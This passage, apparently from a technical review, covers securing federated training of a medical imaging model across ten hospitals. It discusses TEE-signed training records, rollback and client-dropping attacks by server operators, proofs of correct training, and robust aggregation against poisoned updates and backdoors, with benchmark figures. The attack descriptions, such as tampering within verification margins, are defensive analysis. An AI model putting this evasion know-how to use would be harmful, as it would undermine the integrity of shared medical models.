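The auditor needs only the hashes of the scans, so a hospital, a customer or a regulator could do the check. The check works even if most participants are dishonest. However, it detects deviations but doesn't prevent them, and a hospital can always refuse to produce records. The vendor could limit the damage by auditing each round before accepting its updates.

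A record also shows only that the code produced the output at least once. A hospital could run the training several times with different random choices, send the update it prefers and discard the other records. The discarded records would leave no gap in the graph because no later step used their outputs. The agreed code could prevent this kind of selection by fixing the random choices in advance.

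### The cost of the records and the limits of the prototype

Guo and colleagues built a prototype on FLARE and tested it with four clients on Microsoft's cloud. The table shows how much slower training was than in unprotected virtual machines.

| Model | Processor used for training | Loss of throughput with confidential virtual machines alone | Loss with VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, 82 million weights | GPU | 1% | 6% |
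| GPT-2, 124 million weights | GPU | under 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT, 25 million weights | CPU | 4% | 5% |
| BERT, 110 million weights | CPU | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 image model | CPU | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet image model | CPU | 7% | 11% |

The loss stayed below 12% for every model. GPT-2 is close in size to the hospitals' model, so about 10% is a reasonable first estimate for theirs. Signing a record took only about 4 milliseconds, and at the measured speed, hashing a 400-megabyte model would take about 0.3 seconds. Running each step in its own virtual machine and sending the model between machines added more overhead. Reading from the hash-protected disk was 62% slower, which could matter for large scans if the GPU has to wait for them.

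Auditing takes little time and storage. With artificial records for ten clients and 100 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took about 0.2 seconds and 2 megabytes of storage. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, it took 19 seconds.

The prototype does not fully implement the design. On current AMD processors, a virtual machine uses a secret key in its memory to communicate with the security processor. An exclave would instead use a page of memory that only it and the security processor could access, but this requires a firmware change that only AMD can make. Guo and colleagues therefore used a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip that runs in a more privileged part of the same virtual machine.

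They call the resulting guarantees slightly weaker, but the difference could be serious for a machine in a hospital's server room. The virtual TPM signs the records with a key that exists inside the virtual machine, so an administrator who extracted the key could sign false records. The complete design would keep the key in the security processor, but its security also depends on nobody carrying out advanced physical attacks or forging the processor's attestations.

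### Why integrity should not depend on secrecy

Guo and colleagues argue that TEEs unnecessarily make integrity depend on secrecy. In a common design, a hospital's TEE proves what code it is running and then opens an encrypted connection to the server. Anyone who extracts the connection's key from memory can send false updates that the server will attribute to the approved code.

An exclave contains no such key, so the administrator can read every weight and every intermediate result without learning anything that would help them sign a false record. Because researchers have often extracted secrets from TEEs, this is a strong reason to record the steps separately from any attempt to hide them.

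The records do not prevent copying. With a bare exclave, a hospital's administrator could read the global model in every round, so a vendor that sells its model still needs hidden memory.

The vendor could run each step in a locked-down confidential virtual machine and also require a signed record of the step. If a side channel then revealed the weights, the administrator still couldn't pass off a false update as the output of the approved code. The prototype already runs in confidential virtual machines, so its measured slowdown includes the overhead of memory encryption. Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation to hide the hospitals' updates from the server as well.

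### A protected server with a dishonest operator

Putting the server in a TEE hides the hospitals' updates from its operator and stops the operator from altering the code. But the operator still controls the network and the disk. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operator can use this control to manipulate the training.

The operator can withhold some of the updates. Federated learning systems have to tolerate clients that drop out, so the code in the TEE continues without the missing updates. The operator can also pause the TEE and restart it from an older saved state (a *rollback*). The program then repeats a step it has already completed, because the older state has no record of it.

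Wu and colleagues tested two ways of dropping clients. In the first, the operator let only 20 clients contribute to each round instead of 50. In the second, the operator excluded clients that held a particular kind of image, such as trucks. The accuracy for the second case covers only the excluded kind of image.

| Attack | Dataset | One server in a TEE | DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 86.6% |
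| Fewer clients | FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Chosen clients excluded | CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| Chosen clients excluded | FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

Without an attack, the models reached 86.6% and 82.4%. The exact size of the losses is uncertain because the paper gives these figures for 1,000 and 500 rounds of training but reports that the attack tests lasted only 30. The pattern is still plausible. If only one of the ten hospitals treated children, an operator who kept dropping its updates could produce a model that fails on children's scans.

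The operator can roll the server back, leave out a different group of clients and compare the resulting models, even without knowing in advance which clients hold which data.

Repeating a step also threatens privacy. Suppose the operator runs the averaging once with all $K$ clients, giving $A$, and then rolls back and runs it again without client $j$, giving $A_{-j}$. With equal clients, the missing update is

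$$\Delta_j = K A - (K-1)\,A_{-j}$$

If the average change to one weight is 0.013 with all ten hospitals and 0.010 without the fourth, the fourth hospital's update to that weight was $10 \times 0.013 - 9 \times 0.010 = 0.04$. Ten repeats, each leaving out a different hospital, would reveal all ten updates, although the TEE never released any of them. If the program sets no minimum number of clients, the operator can avoid the repeats by letting only one update reach the program.

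VerifiableFL's graph would expose some of this, because each hospital could check that the inputs of the averaging step include the hash of its own update, and complain if they don't. With ten named hospitals that take part in every round, an unexplained absence would be easy to notice. A repeated step is harder to catch, since the operator could withhold the record of the second run.

DIST-FL instead spreads the server over several machines, each with its own TEE. To tolerate $f$ dishonest operators, it needs $2f + 1$ servers. With three servers, one operator can be dishonest. The design adds two protections:

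1. **A shared ledger.** The servers keep a common record to which they can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. The leading server's TEE must enter the chosen clients and the combined model there before it reveals them. A server that rolls back can't replace an entry that the others already have.
2. **Proof of input.** Before averaging, the leading server sends the others a list of the updates it has received. They supply any that are missing. It can start only when $f + 1$ servers, including itself, have confirmed the list, so at least one honest server has had the chance to add missing updates.

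In the main test, DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single server in a TEE. Wu and colleagues write that it matches the single server's performance, but it matches only the accuracy. The largest model in the tests was 13 megabytes, about a thirtieth the size of the hospitals' model, so the delay for the hospitals is uncertain. They would probably notice it less if local training took up most of each round.

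The paper also proposes ways to speed up the system, but some weaken its security. For instance, if the servers check the ledger only at the end of training, an operator can extract updates before then. DIST-FL assumes that nobody can read the TEEs' memory and that different people run the servers. If the vendor rented all three machines from one cloud company, a single dishonest operator there could control them all. The hospitals could ask for one server run by the vendor, one by a hospital and one by an outside organisation.

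### Checking the training with less special hardware

Other methods need either no TEE at the hospital or only a protected CPU, but none of those in the table hides the weights from the hospital.

| Method | Protected hardware at the hospital | Added cost | Someone outside sees the scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every training step | none | about 15 minutes per step for one image model | no |
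| Replay of parts of the training by outsiders | none | 14–29% when they check 5% of it | yes |
| Signed log made by disguised software | none | up to 19% more time | no |
| Spot checks by a protected CPU | CPU only | 4–31%, depending on the task and the number of checks | no |

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical certificate that shows a computation was correct without revealing anything about the private data. A hospital could prove that it followed the agreed training steps on scans that match a published hash, without showing anyone the scans or trusting a chip maker. But the proof is slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per training step for a system called Kaizen. At that speed, proving the roughly 300 steps in one hospital's round would take more than three days.

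Proving that training ran correctly is much faster when only a small part of the model is trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for language models when only small added layers are trained. Checking the proof for an entire run took less than a fifth of a second. This approach could suit a project that adapts a finished model, but not one that trains all 100 million weights.

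A trainer can also prove how well the finished model performs instead of proving each training step. In the system that Liang and colleagues propose, the trainer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The proof does not show which code or data produced the model, or whether it contains a backdoor.

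Proofs are more practical for the server, because combining updates is far simpler than training. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a server that proves, without revealing the updates, that it screened and averaged them by the agreed rule. Such a proof could replace a TEE as evidence of correct averaging, but it would not hide the updates from the server or show how the hospitals produced them.

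#### Replaying parts of the training

In *proof of learning*, the trainer saves the model at regular intervals and records which data it used between saves. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and compares the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later research found ways to fake these records with less work than honest training takes.

Honest reruns on different processors don't give identical weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could tamper with training while staying within this margin. At each step, the attacker pushed the model towards a wrong answer on one chosen example, as far as the check would allow. The table shows how often the answer changed while the training still passed a standard proof-of-learning check.

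| Model | Interval of 1 step | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, images | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, text | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large, text | 2% | 5% | 11% |

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack either. In a separate test without these checks, the attacker changed all ten targeted answers, but the image model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

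Su and colleagues propose comparing the gradients instead of the weights, allowing a margin based on honest runs on many kinds of GPU. No attack succeeded against this check. It added 14.3% overhead to training when a committee of five verifiers replayed 5% of the steps in intervals of 2,000 steps. A hospital's round has only about 300 steps, so the intervals would have to be shorter. With intervals of 100 steps, the overhead was 29%.

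The method was designed for companies that rent computing power, and it suits hospitals poorly because the verifiers need the training data to replay an interval. Su and colleagues offer no privacy during these checks, and showing patients' scans to a committee would defeat the main purpose of federated learning.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs its checks on the trainer's own machine. The software adds a short fingerprint of the weights to a signed log at every step and occasionally repeats a step. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with two billion weights. In the fast version, a disguised program holds the signing secrets, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify it. A hospital administrator has complete control of the machine and plenty of time to study the program, so a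 vendor should be reluctant to rely on that assumption.

#### Spot checks by a protected CPU

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use a protected CPU to check an ordinary GPU. The GPU calculates the gradients, which is the slow part. The TEE keeps the trusted copy of the model and applies the changes. After the GPU has submitted its result for a step, the TEE secretly decides whether to recalculate that step. If it checks each step with probability $p$, and the GPU cheats on $M$ steps by more than the permitted margin, the chance of catching it at least once is

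$$1 - (1-p)^M$$

With $p$ at 10%, the TEE would have a 99.5% chance of catching a GPU that cheats on 50 steps, but only a 65% chance of catching one that cheats on ten.

In the tests on language models, these checks added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time. Running all the training in the protected CPU took eight to nine times as long as on the GPU. The image tests are more relevant to the hospitals, and in those, checking a step was much slower relative to training. Checking only 2% of the steps added 13% to the training time, and checking 5% added 31%. If 2% of the steps are checked, the chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps is only 64%.

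The TEE also has to allow for rounding differences, which a dishonest GPU could use to slightly alter every step. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the differences found by the checks and stop the training if the total gets too large. This limits the harm from small alterations but doesn't eliminate it.

Their other safeguard depends on why someone would cheat. They consider a company that has promised *differential privacy*, which limits each person's influence on the model and adds noise, but wants to cheat to get a more accurate model. In their tests, cheating on up to 50 steps brought little benefit, so they tolerate it. A hospital might instead want to plant a backdoor, and Ge and colleagues did not test whether 50 steps would be enough for that. They also calculate that in the worst case, a few false steps aimed at one person could weaken that person's privacy guarantee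 by a factor of hundreds.

For hospitals that will receive the model anyway, spot checks are the most promising of these alternatives. The scans stay in the building, and the GPU doesn't need a TEE. The hospital still needs a protected CPU and enough computing power for the checks. The tests used a server with 64 virtual processors and 512 gigabytes of memory.

### Parties the project must still trust

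The chip maker certifies the keys that sign the records. It could certify a false key, or a government could force it to. Using chips from several manufacturers, as suggested for FLUTE, would limit the damage to integrity because a flaw in one brand would affect only some of the hospitals' records, but it would not keep the model secret.

The builder of the software image turns the reviewed code into the program that the machines run. An auditor can confirm that a machine loaded the image with the approved hash, but a dishonest builder could have added unreviewed code to it. The project can ask a second organisation to build the image from the same reviewed code and compare the hashes. This works only if the build process produces the same file every time.

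A corrupted attestation service could send the decryption key to an altered machine. SecFL's policy manager runs in a trusted execution environment, so the hospitals can check its code before they rely on it, but they then depend on the chip maker again. VerifiableFL needs less trust here because nobody has to trust the storage service that holds the signed records, and every hospital can run its own audit.

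The data supplier can still provide false labels. The hashes show that a hospital used the same scans in every round, and a record can show that it ran the agreed cleaning program on them, but neither shows that the labels were correct before the first hash.

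## Screening updates for damage

Verified code can still produce a harmful update. If a hospital's data team has deleted the tumour outlines from a thousand scans, the agreed program trains on false data, and its update teaches the model to miss tumours. The server therefore has to check the updates themselves. This screening may also detect updates from a hospital that mislabelled its scans by accident.

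### Rules for combining updates

*Robust aggregation* means combining updates by a rule that limits the influence of outlying ones. The two simplest rules treat each weight separately. The *median* takes the middle of the $K$ changes that the clients propose for weight $j$:

$$\Delta[j] = \mathrm{median}\big(\Delta_1[j], \ldots, \Delta_K[j]\big)$$

The *trimmed mean* sorts the proposals, drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $\Delta_{(i)}[j]$ is the $i$-th smallest proposal, the result is

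$$\Delta[j] = \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m}\Delta_{(i)}[j]$$

*Krum* compares whole updates. It assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious and gives each client a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours, $N_k$:

$$s_k = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.

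A *norm limit*, or norm clipping, shortens any update longer than $M$ and leaves its direction alone. The server then averages as usual:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\big(1,\; \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M\big)}$$

*FLTrust* needs a small dataset that the server trusts. The server trains on it in every round to get its own update, $\Delta_0$, and gives each client a trust score $S_k$:

$$S_k = \max\big(0,\, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k S_k}\sum_k S_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

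The cosine between two updates is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. FLTrust gives no weight to updates whose cosine with the server's own update, $\Delta_0$, is negative, and it rescales the rest to the length of $\Delta_0$.

According to the conditions that Zhang and colleagues list in their benchmark, the median and the trimmed mean can in theory tolerate up to four malicious clients out of ten, and Krum up to three. Bulyan, which adds a form of trimming to Krum, can tolerate only one, so it would not suit a project that plans for two dishonest hospitals. The analyses behind these conditions assume that the clients have similar data.

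### A worked example

Five hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 to one weight, and the last is malicious. The mean is $14/5 = 2.8$, almost three times the honest hospitals' average of 1.0. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 10 and gives $3.1/3$, or about 1.03. Krum, with $f=1$, scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score. Each update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the update of 10 scores about 160, so Krum picks 1.0.

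A careful attacker would send 1.09, which is just inside the honest range, so a rule that looks for outliers would have no basis for rejecting it. The mean becomes 1.018 and the trimmed mean 1.03. After 100 such rounds, the weight would be 1.8 too high with the mean and 3 too high with the trimmed mean, compared with an honest total of 100. The trimmed mean does worse because it discards the 0.9 that would have partly offset the attack, and gives the attacker a third of the average instead of a fifth.

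The 2–3% error, which may be harmless, is small only because the honest hospitals almost agree. Suppose instead that they propose −0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.1, which average 0.1, and the attacker sends −0.89. The table shows all three cases, with a norm limit of 1.2 and a trusted update equal to the honest average.

| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 1.09 | Honest hospitals disagree, attacker sends −0.89 |
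|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 1.018 | −0.098 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 | −0.23 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.89 |
| Norm limit, then mean | 1.04 | 1.018 | −0.098 |
| FLTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In the last column, every rule except FLTrust moves the weight in the wrong direction, and Krum selects the attacker's value. Over 100 such rounds, the mean would lower the weight by 9.8 when it should have risen by 10. In practice, honest updates would probably start to pull the weight back as it drifted. The example also overstates how well FLTrust works, because with a single weight the rule can only return the server's value. With 100 million weights, an update can point roughly the same way as the server's and still do damage.

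### Accuracy without an attack

A rule that discards honest updates can make the model worse even when nobody attacks. Two groups of researchers measured this on CIFAR-10. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 clients, up to 10% of them malicious in the tests shown below. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) used ten clients with evenly divided data, five of them malicious.

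| Rule | 20 clients, no attack | 20 clients, "Little Is Enough" | 20 clients, Min-Max | 10 clients, no attack | 10 clients, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 66.4% | 2.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% | 66.4% | 1.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | – | 66.6% | 65.5% |
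| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Without any attack, Krum lowered accuracy by seven to nine percentage points because it learns from only one client per round. With ten hospitals, it would discard nine of every ten updates. Multi-Krum avoided almost all of this loss. The median lowered accuracy by 20 points in one experiment but only 1 point in the other, probably because clients in the first experiment sent a gradient after every batch. These gradients vary more than the results of longer local training. Neither research group tested a norm limit, but a limit above the norm of every honest update would change nothing without an attack.

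In the last column, half the clients are malicious. This is a harsher test than the rules' designers intended, because rules that rely on an honest majority cannot be expected to work under it. Krum and Multi-Krum still withstood reversed updates, but on handwritten digits with flipped labels their accuracy fell from about 98% to about 49%. Kritharakis and colleagues attribute this drop to the malicious updates being more similar to one another than the honest ones were.

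The defences reduced performance most on a news recommendation task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked a user's clicked articles above other articles, on a scale where 50 is random guessing. With no attacker, plain averaging scored 65.2, the trimmed mean 61.3, the median 54.1 and Krum 52.9. The median and Krum, two of the best-known defences, thus removed most of what the model had learned.

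### Hospitals with unusual patients

Suppose one of the ten hospitals treats children. Training on its scans changes one weight by 1.0, while the other nine hospitals' updates leave that weight unchanged. The mean moves the weight by 0.1 per round, so the model slowly learns from the children's scans. The median and the trimmed mean leave it unchanged, and Krum would pick one of the nine similar updates. The children's hospital did nothing wrong, but these rules compare only the values in the updates, so they cannot distinguish rare patients from false data.

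FLTrust can penalize clients whose data differs from the trusted dataset. If the vendor's own scans all come from adults, the children's hospital may get a low trust score in every round. A norm limit is gentler, since it keeps the direction of every update and shortens only those that exceed the limit.

A loss of this kind can be hard to see in the overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 68% overall accuracy but averaged only 52% per class, because the common class raised the overall figure. Under attack, the figures were 48% and 27%. The vendor should therefore measure accuracy separately for each hospital and each important group of patients.

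### Results from the 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences. The table gives averages over eight attacks that falsify updates and seven targeted attacks, most of which plant backdoors through false data. DnC removes the updates that lie furthest along the direction in which updates vary most. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy, false updates | CIFAR-10 accuracy, false updates | MNIST, success of targeted attacks | CIFAR-10, success of targeted attacks |
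|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

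No defence did best on every measure. FLTrust preserved accuracy best, but on CIFAR-10 it let almost half of the targeted attacks succeed. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked most targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but did little to preserve accuracy against false updates. The norm limit barely affected targeted attacks, probably because training on false data produces updates of ordinary length.

The right choice therefore depends on the threat model. If the hospitals run verified code in intact TEEs, false data is the main remaining threat, so the last two columns matter most and Multi-Krum or FLAME would be reasonable candidates. On ordinary machines, the vendor also has to expect false updates, which makes FLTrust more attractive if the vendor has suitable scans of its own.

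Uneven data weakened almost every defence. On MNIST, with clients that sent an update after each training step, the median's accuracy under attack fell from 91.9% with similar data to 52.3% with uneven data. FLAME's fell from 94.4% to 55.0%, but FLTrust's fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. FLTrust did better partly because its trusted data had the same mix of examples as the clients' data overall, so a vendor whose scans come from a single hospital would probably see a smaller benefit.

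The "Little Is Enough" attack did much more damage in the EnCAgg experiments than in the benchmark. In the benchmark, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.1% with the attack and 71.2% without it. In the EnCAgg experiments, the attack cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 82.0% to 37.1% with at most 10% of clients malicious. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack's standard formula gave too small a change on CIFAR-10 and that an attacker would need to tune it by hand. A defence can therefore look strong because the researchers who tested it didn't tune the attack.

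Computing time should not be the deciding factor in screening updates from ten hospitals. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median took between 15 and 53 times as long as plain averaging, but averaging ten updates takes very little time. DnC took 735 times as long, and DeepSight, which also examines how each client's model behaves on random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long.

### Defences from late 2025 and 2026

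Newer defences try to keep more of the honest updates, usually by giving the server extra information. Kritharakis and colleagues let the server test each client's model on trusted data. The server then splits the models into two groups by error and averages only the group with lower error. When half the clients were malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 64.9% and 65.5% under three simple attacks, compared with 67.0% without an attack.

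The server had 5,000 trusted images for this test, as many as each client had for training and more than many projects could set aside. The method also makes two groups even when every client is honest. This did little harm in the tests, which used only evenly divided data, but it could repeatedly exclude the children's hospital. A backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary scans would not raise the error, so it could end up in the good group.

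EnCAgg instead relies on at least two clients that the server knows to be honest. It reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It looks for a dense group of updates, using the distance between the updates of two known honest clients to decide what counts as close. A small generator adds artificial points at the edge of the group so that scattered honest updates can join it, and the server averages the real updates in the enlarged group.

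On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy without an attack and stayed above 80% with up to 60% malicious clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also designed an attack that hides its changes outside the two directions. Against this attack, EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy with up to 60% malicious clients, while the other defences fell to 76% or less. Removing the generator lowered the results on news recommendation by only about 0.1 points, so it seems to matter little.

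The ten hospitals could not easily supply two clients known to be honest, because the threat model allows any two of them to be dishonest. The vendor could run two clients itself, each with some of its own scans. But if the two clients' scans were very similar, the distance between their updates would be small, and EnCAgg might treat honest hospitals as outsiders.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, address a different weakness. Most defences give equal weight to the clients that pass the filter, which can leave some kinds of example with too little influence. Their method, FedLAW, learns each client's share $a_k$ of the average together with the model:

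$$\min_{w,\,a}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, \ell_k(w), \qquad \sum_k a_k = 1, \quad 0 \le a_k \le t, \quad \text{at most } s \text{ shares above zero}$$

Here $\ell_k(w)$ is the error of the model $w$ on client $k$'s data. For ten hospitals, the vendor could set $s=8$ to exclude two in each round and $t=0.2$ so that none contributes more than a fifth of the average.

In tests with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, compared with 62.2% for the next-best defence. With more uneven data and reversed gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2%. FedLAW needs two exchanges between the server and the clients in each training step, but Parsa and colleagues found that faster learning made up for much of the extra communication.

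FedLAW also relies on each client to report its own error. It reduces the share of clients that report high errors, so a hospital with difficult cases could lose influence, and a dishonest hospital could gain influence by reporting a low error. Parsa and colleagues give a separate proof for clients that falsify both their errors and their gradients, but the vendor should test this case on its own data.

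### Six common faults in tests of defences

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six pitfalls in how researchers had tested them.

| Pitfall | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Data that resists attacks anyway | about 30% used only MNIST | the dataset may deserve the credit |
| Similar data on all clients | about 50% | malicious updates are easier to spot |
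| A slow training method | about 40% | the attacker gets more rounds in which to do damage |
| Only small federations | 76% did not test the cross-device setting | the defence may need records that phones cannot supply |
| Simple attacks | about 40% | real attackers can adapt to the defence |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% did not report results per client | some clients may do much worse than the average |

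They then retested three defences, the first being the trimmed mean, with 20% of clients malicious. The Stat-Opt attack lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by about 50 points on CIFAR-10. On small pictures of clothing, making the data more uneven lowered its accuracy under attack from 80% to 59%, and the stronger Dyn-Opt attack lowered it to 51%.

The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't match the prediction. It made no mistakes on MNIST or the clothing pictures. On handwriting from many different people, it missed every malicious client. Khan and colleagues also wrote an attack whose updates stay close to the prediction. Against it, with the slower training method and 20% malicious clients on MNIST, FLDetector missed all the malicious clients and removed 45% of the honest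 ones.

The third, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. The server stores all the updates from the original training and uses them to estimate how training would have gone without the malicious clients, asking the honest ones for new updates only occasionally. On the varied handwriting and on CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 percentage points below the original accuracy. In one comparison, FedRecover used new updates in a fifth of its rounds and reached about 76% accuracy. Restarting training with only the honest clients reached about 80% when it was stopped after 40 rounds to match FedRecover's number of new updates.

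Much of FedRecover's original success was due to the choice of training method. The earlier tests used 2,000 rounds of a slow method, in which the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, the model reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds and the attack reduced accuracy only to 96%, which left little to repair. Storing updates can also take a lot of space, as the ten hospitals would produce 4 gigabytes per round, or 400 gigabytes over 100 rounds.

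On a language task with over 300,000 clients, the Stat-Opt attack did not affect plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. A large federation of phones may therefore need much less screening than a federation of ten hospitals.

### Checking a defence claim

A vendor can use the following questions to judge a paper or a supplier's claim that a defence works.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
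|---|---|
| How accurate is the model without an attack, compared with plain averaging? | The answer covers only results under attack. |
| How difficult and how varied was the data? | The tests used only MNIST or divided the data evenly. |
| Did the attackers know the rule and tune their attack to it? | They sent only noise, reversed updates or flipped labels. |
| Did the tests include backdoors? | The only measure was overall accuracy. |
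| Does the training method match the project's? | The plain model took thousands of rounds to train, or reached a much lower accuracy than others report. |
| How many clients were there, and how many were malicious? | The federation was far larger or smaller than the project's, or the rule needs the exact number of attackers. |
| How often did the defence reject honest clients? | The answer gives only the share of attackers that it caught. |
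| How did the worst-served client do? | The answer is an average over all clients. |
| What does the server need? | It needs trusted data, known honest clients or a long history that the project doesn't have. |
| Must the server see each client's update? | The project also promises secure aggregation. |

The best evidence would come from a trial on the vendor's own model. The vendor could divide its scans among ten simulated hospitals, give one of them only unusual patients, and have a colleague who knows the screening rule attack from two of the others.

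### Screening updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation protects the hospitals' scans by hiding the individual updates, but most of these defences need to inspect those updates. In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the random numbers cancel in the sum. In the worked example, the server would learn only that the five updates add up to 14. It could calculate the mean of 2.8, but not the median, the trimmed mean or a Krum score, and it could not distinguish these updates from five honest updates of 2.8.

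Without secure aggregation, attackers could reconstruct scans from the hospitals' updates. But secure aggregation also prevents screening, so one hospital could overwrite the model unless something replaces that check. Several designs at least partly avoid this choice.

| Design | What the server's operator sees | What the project can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening inside a TEE | the combined model | any rule | depends on the TEE |
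| Proof that each update is within limits | the combined model | length or other fixed limits | harmful updates within the limits pass |
| Secure aggregation in small groups | one sum per group | any rule, applied to groups | one dishonest member spoils a group |
| Sharing predictions instead of updates | each client's predictions | whether predictions agree | requires a different way of training |
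| Testing only the combined model | the combined model | accuracy, including for each patient group | cannot identify the attacker |

Screening inside a TEE is the most flexible of these designs because the screening program can use Multi-Krum, FLTrust or any other rule. The hospitals check the program's code by attestation, then send it their encrypted updates. Ten updates take up 4 gigabytes, which fits easily in a confidential virtual machine. The program should release only the combined model and the names of hospitals whose updates it rejected.

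This design concentrates the risk in one machine. Someone who broke into the TEE could read all ten updates, so the server should be in a data centre where neither the vendor nor the hospitals can open it. The operator could also withhold updates or replay the aggregation to isolate one hospital's contribution. DIST-FL tries to prevent this by using several servers.

In the second design, each hospital attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is no longer than $M$. This should take far less computation than proving hundreds of training steps, because the proof covers only a calculation on the finished update. Hospitals that already run verified code could skip the proof, because the agreed program could shorten the update and a signed record would show that it had done so.

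Limiting the length of each update to $M$ stops a hospital from replacing the model in one round. With ten equal hospitals, no update could move the average by more than $M/10$. But the careful attacker who sends 1.09 would pass, and the benchmark suggests that most backdoors would too. The project would also have to lower $M$ during training, because honest updates usually shrink and a fixed limit would let the attacker send updates increasingly larger than honest ones.

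Small groups offer a compromise between secrecy and inspection. Suppose the ten hospitals form five pairs, and the server sees the sum for each pair. Two dishonest hospitals can spoil at most two pairs, so at least three of the five sums used to compute the median are still honest. With two groups of five, they could spoil both. But pairs hide much less, because a hospital that colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the sum to reveal its partner's.

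Some evidence about grouping is discouraging. A defence called Bucketing averages updates in random groups before screening them, though it does this to cope with uneven data rather than to keep secrets. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its accuracy under false updates was 38.5% on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10, the lowest of all the defences and well below plain averaging. They applied Krum to the groups, so another rule might do better.

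In Cronus, one of the defences that Khan and colleagues reviewed, clients send their models' predictions instead of updates. The server combines the predictions, and the clients use the result to improve their own models. The server never sees a client's weights, and predictions contain far fewer numbers than updates, which leaves less room to hide an attack. But every client has a working model of its own, which would not suit a vendor that wants to keep the model from the hospitals.

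For the ten hospitals, a reasonable design would limit the length of updates in the verified client code and screen them inside a TEE on the server. If the hospitals do not trust the TEE with their updates, the vendor can keep secure aggregation and the length limit, and test each new global model on its own scans before accepting it. If accuracy fell, the vendor would have to reject the whole round without knowing which hospital was responsible. It could also miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in its test scans.
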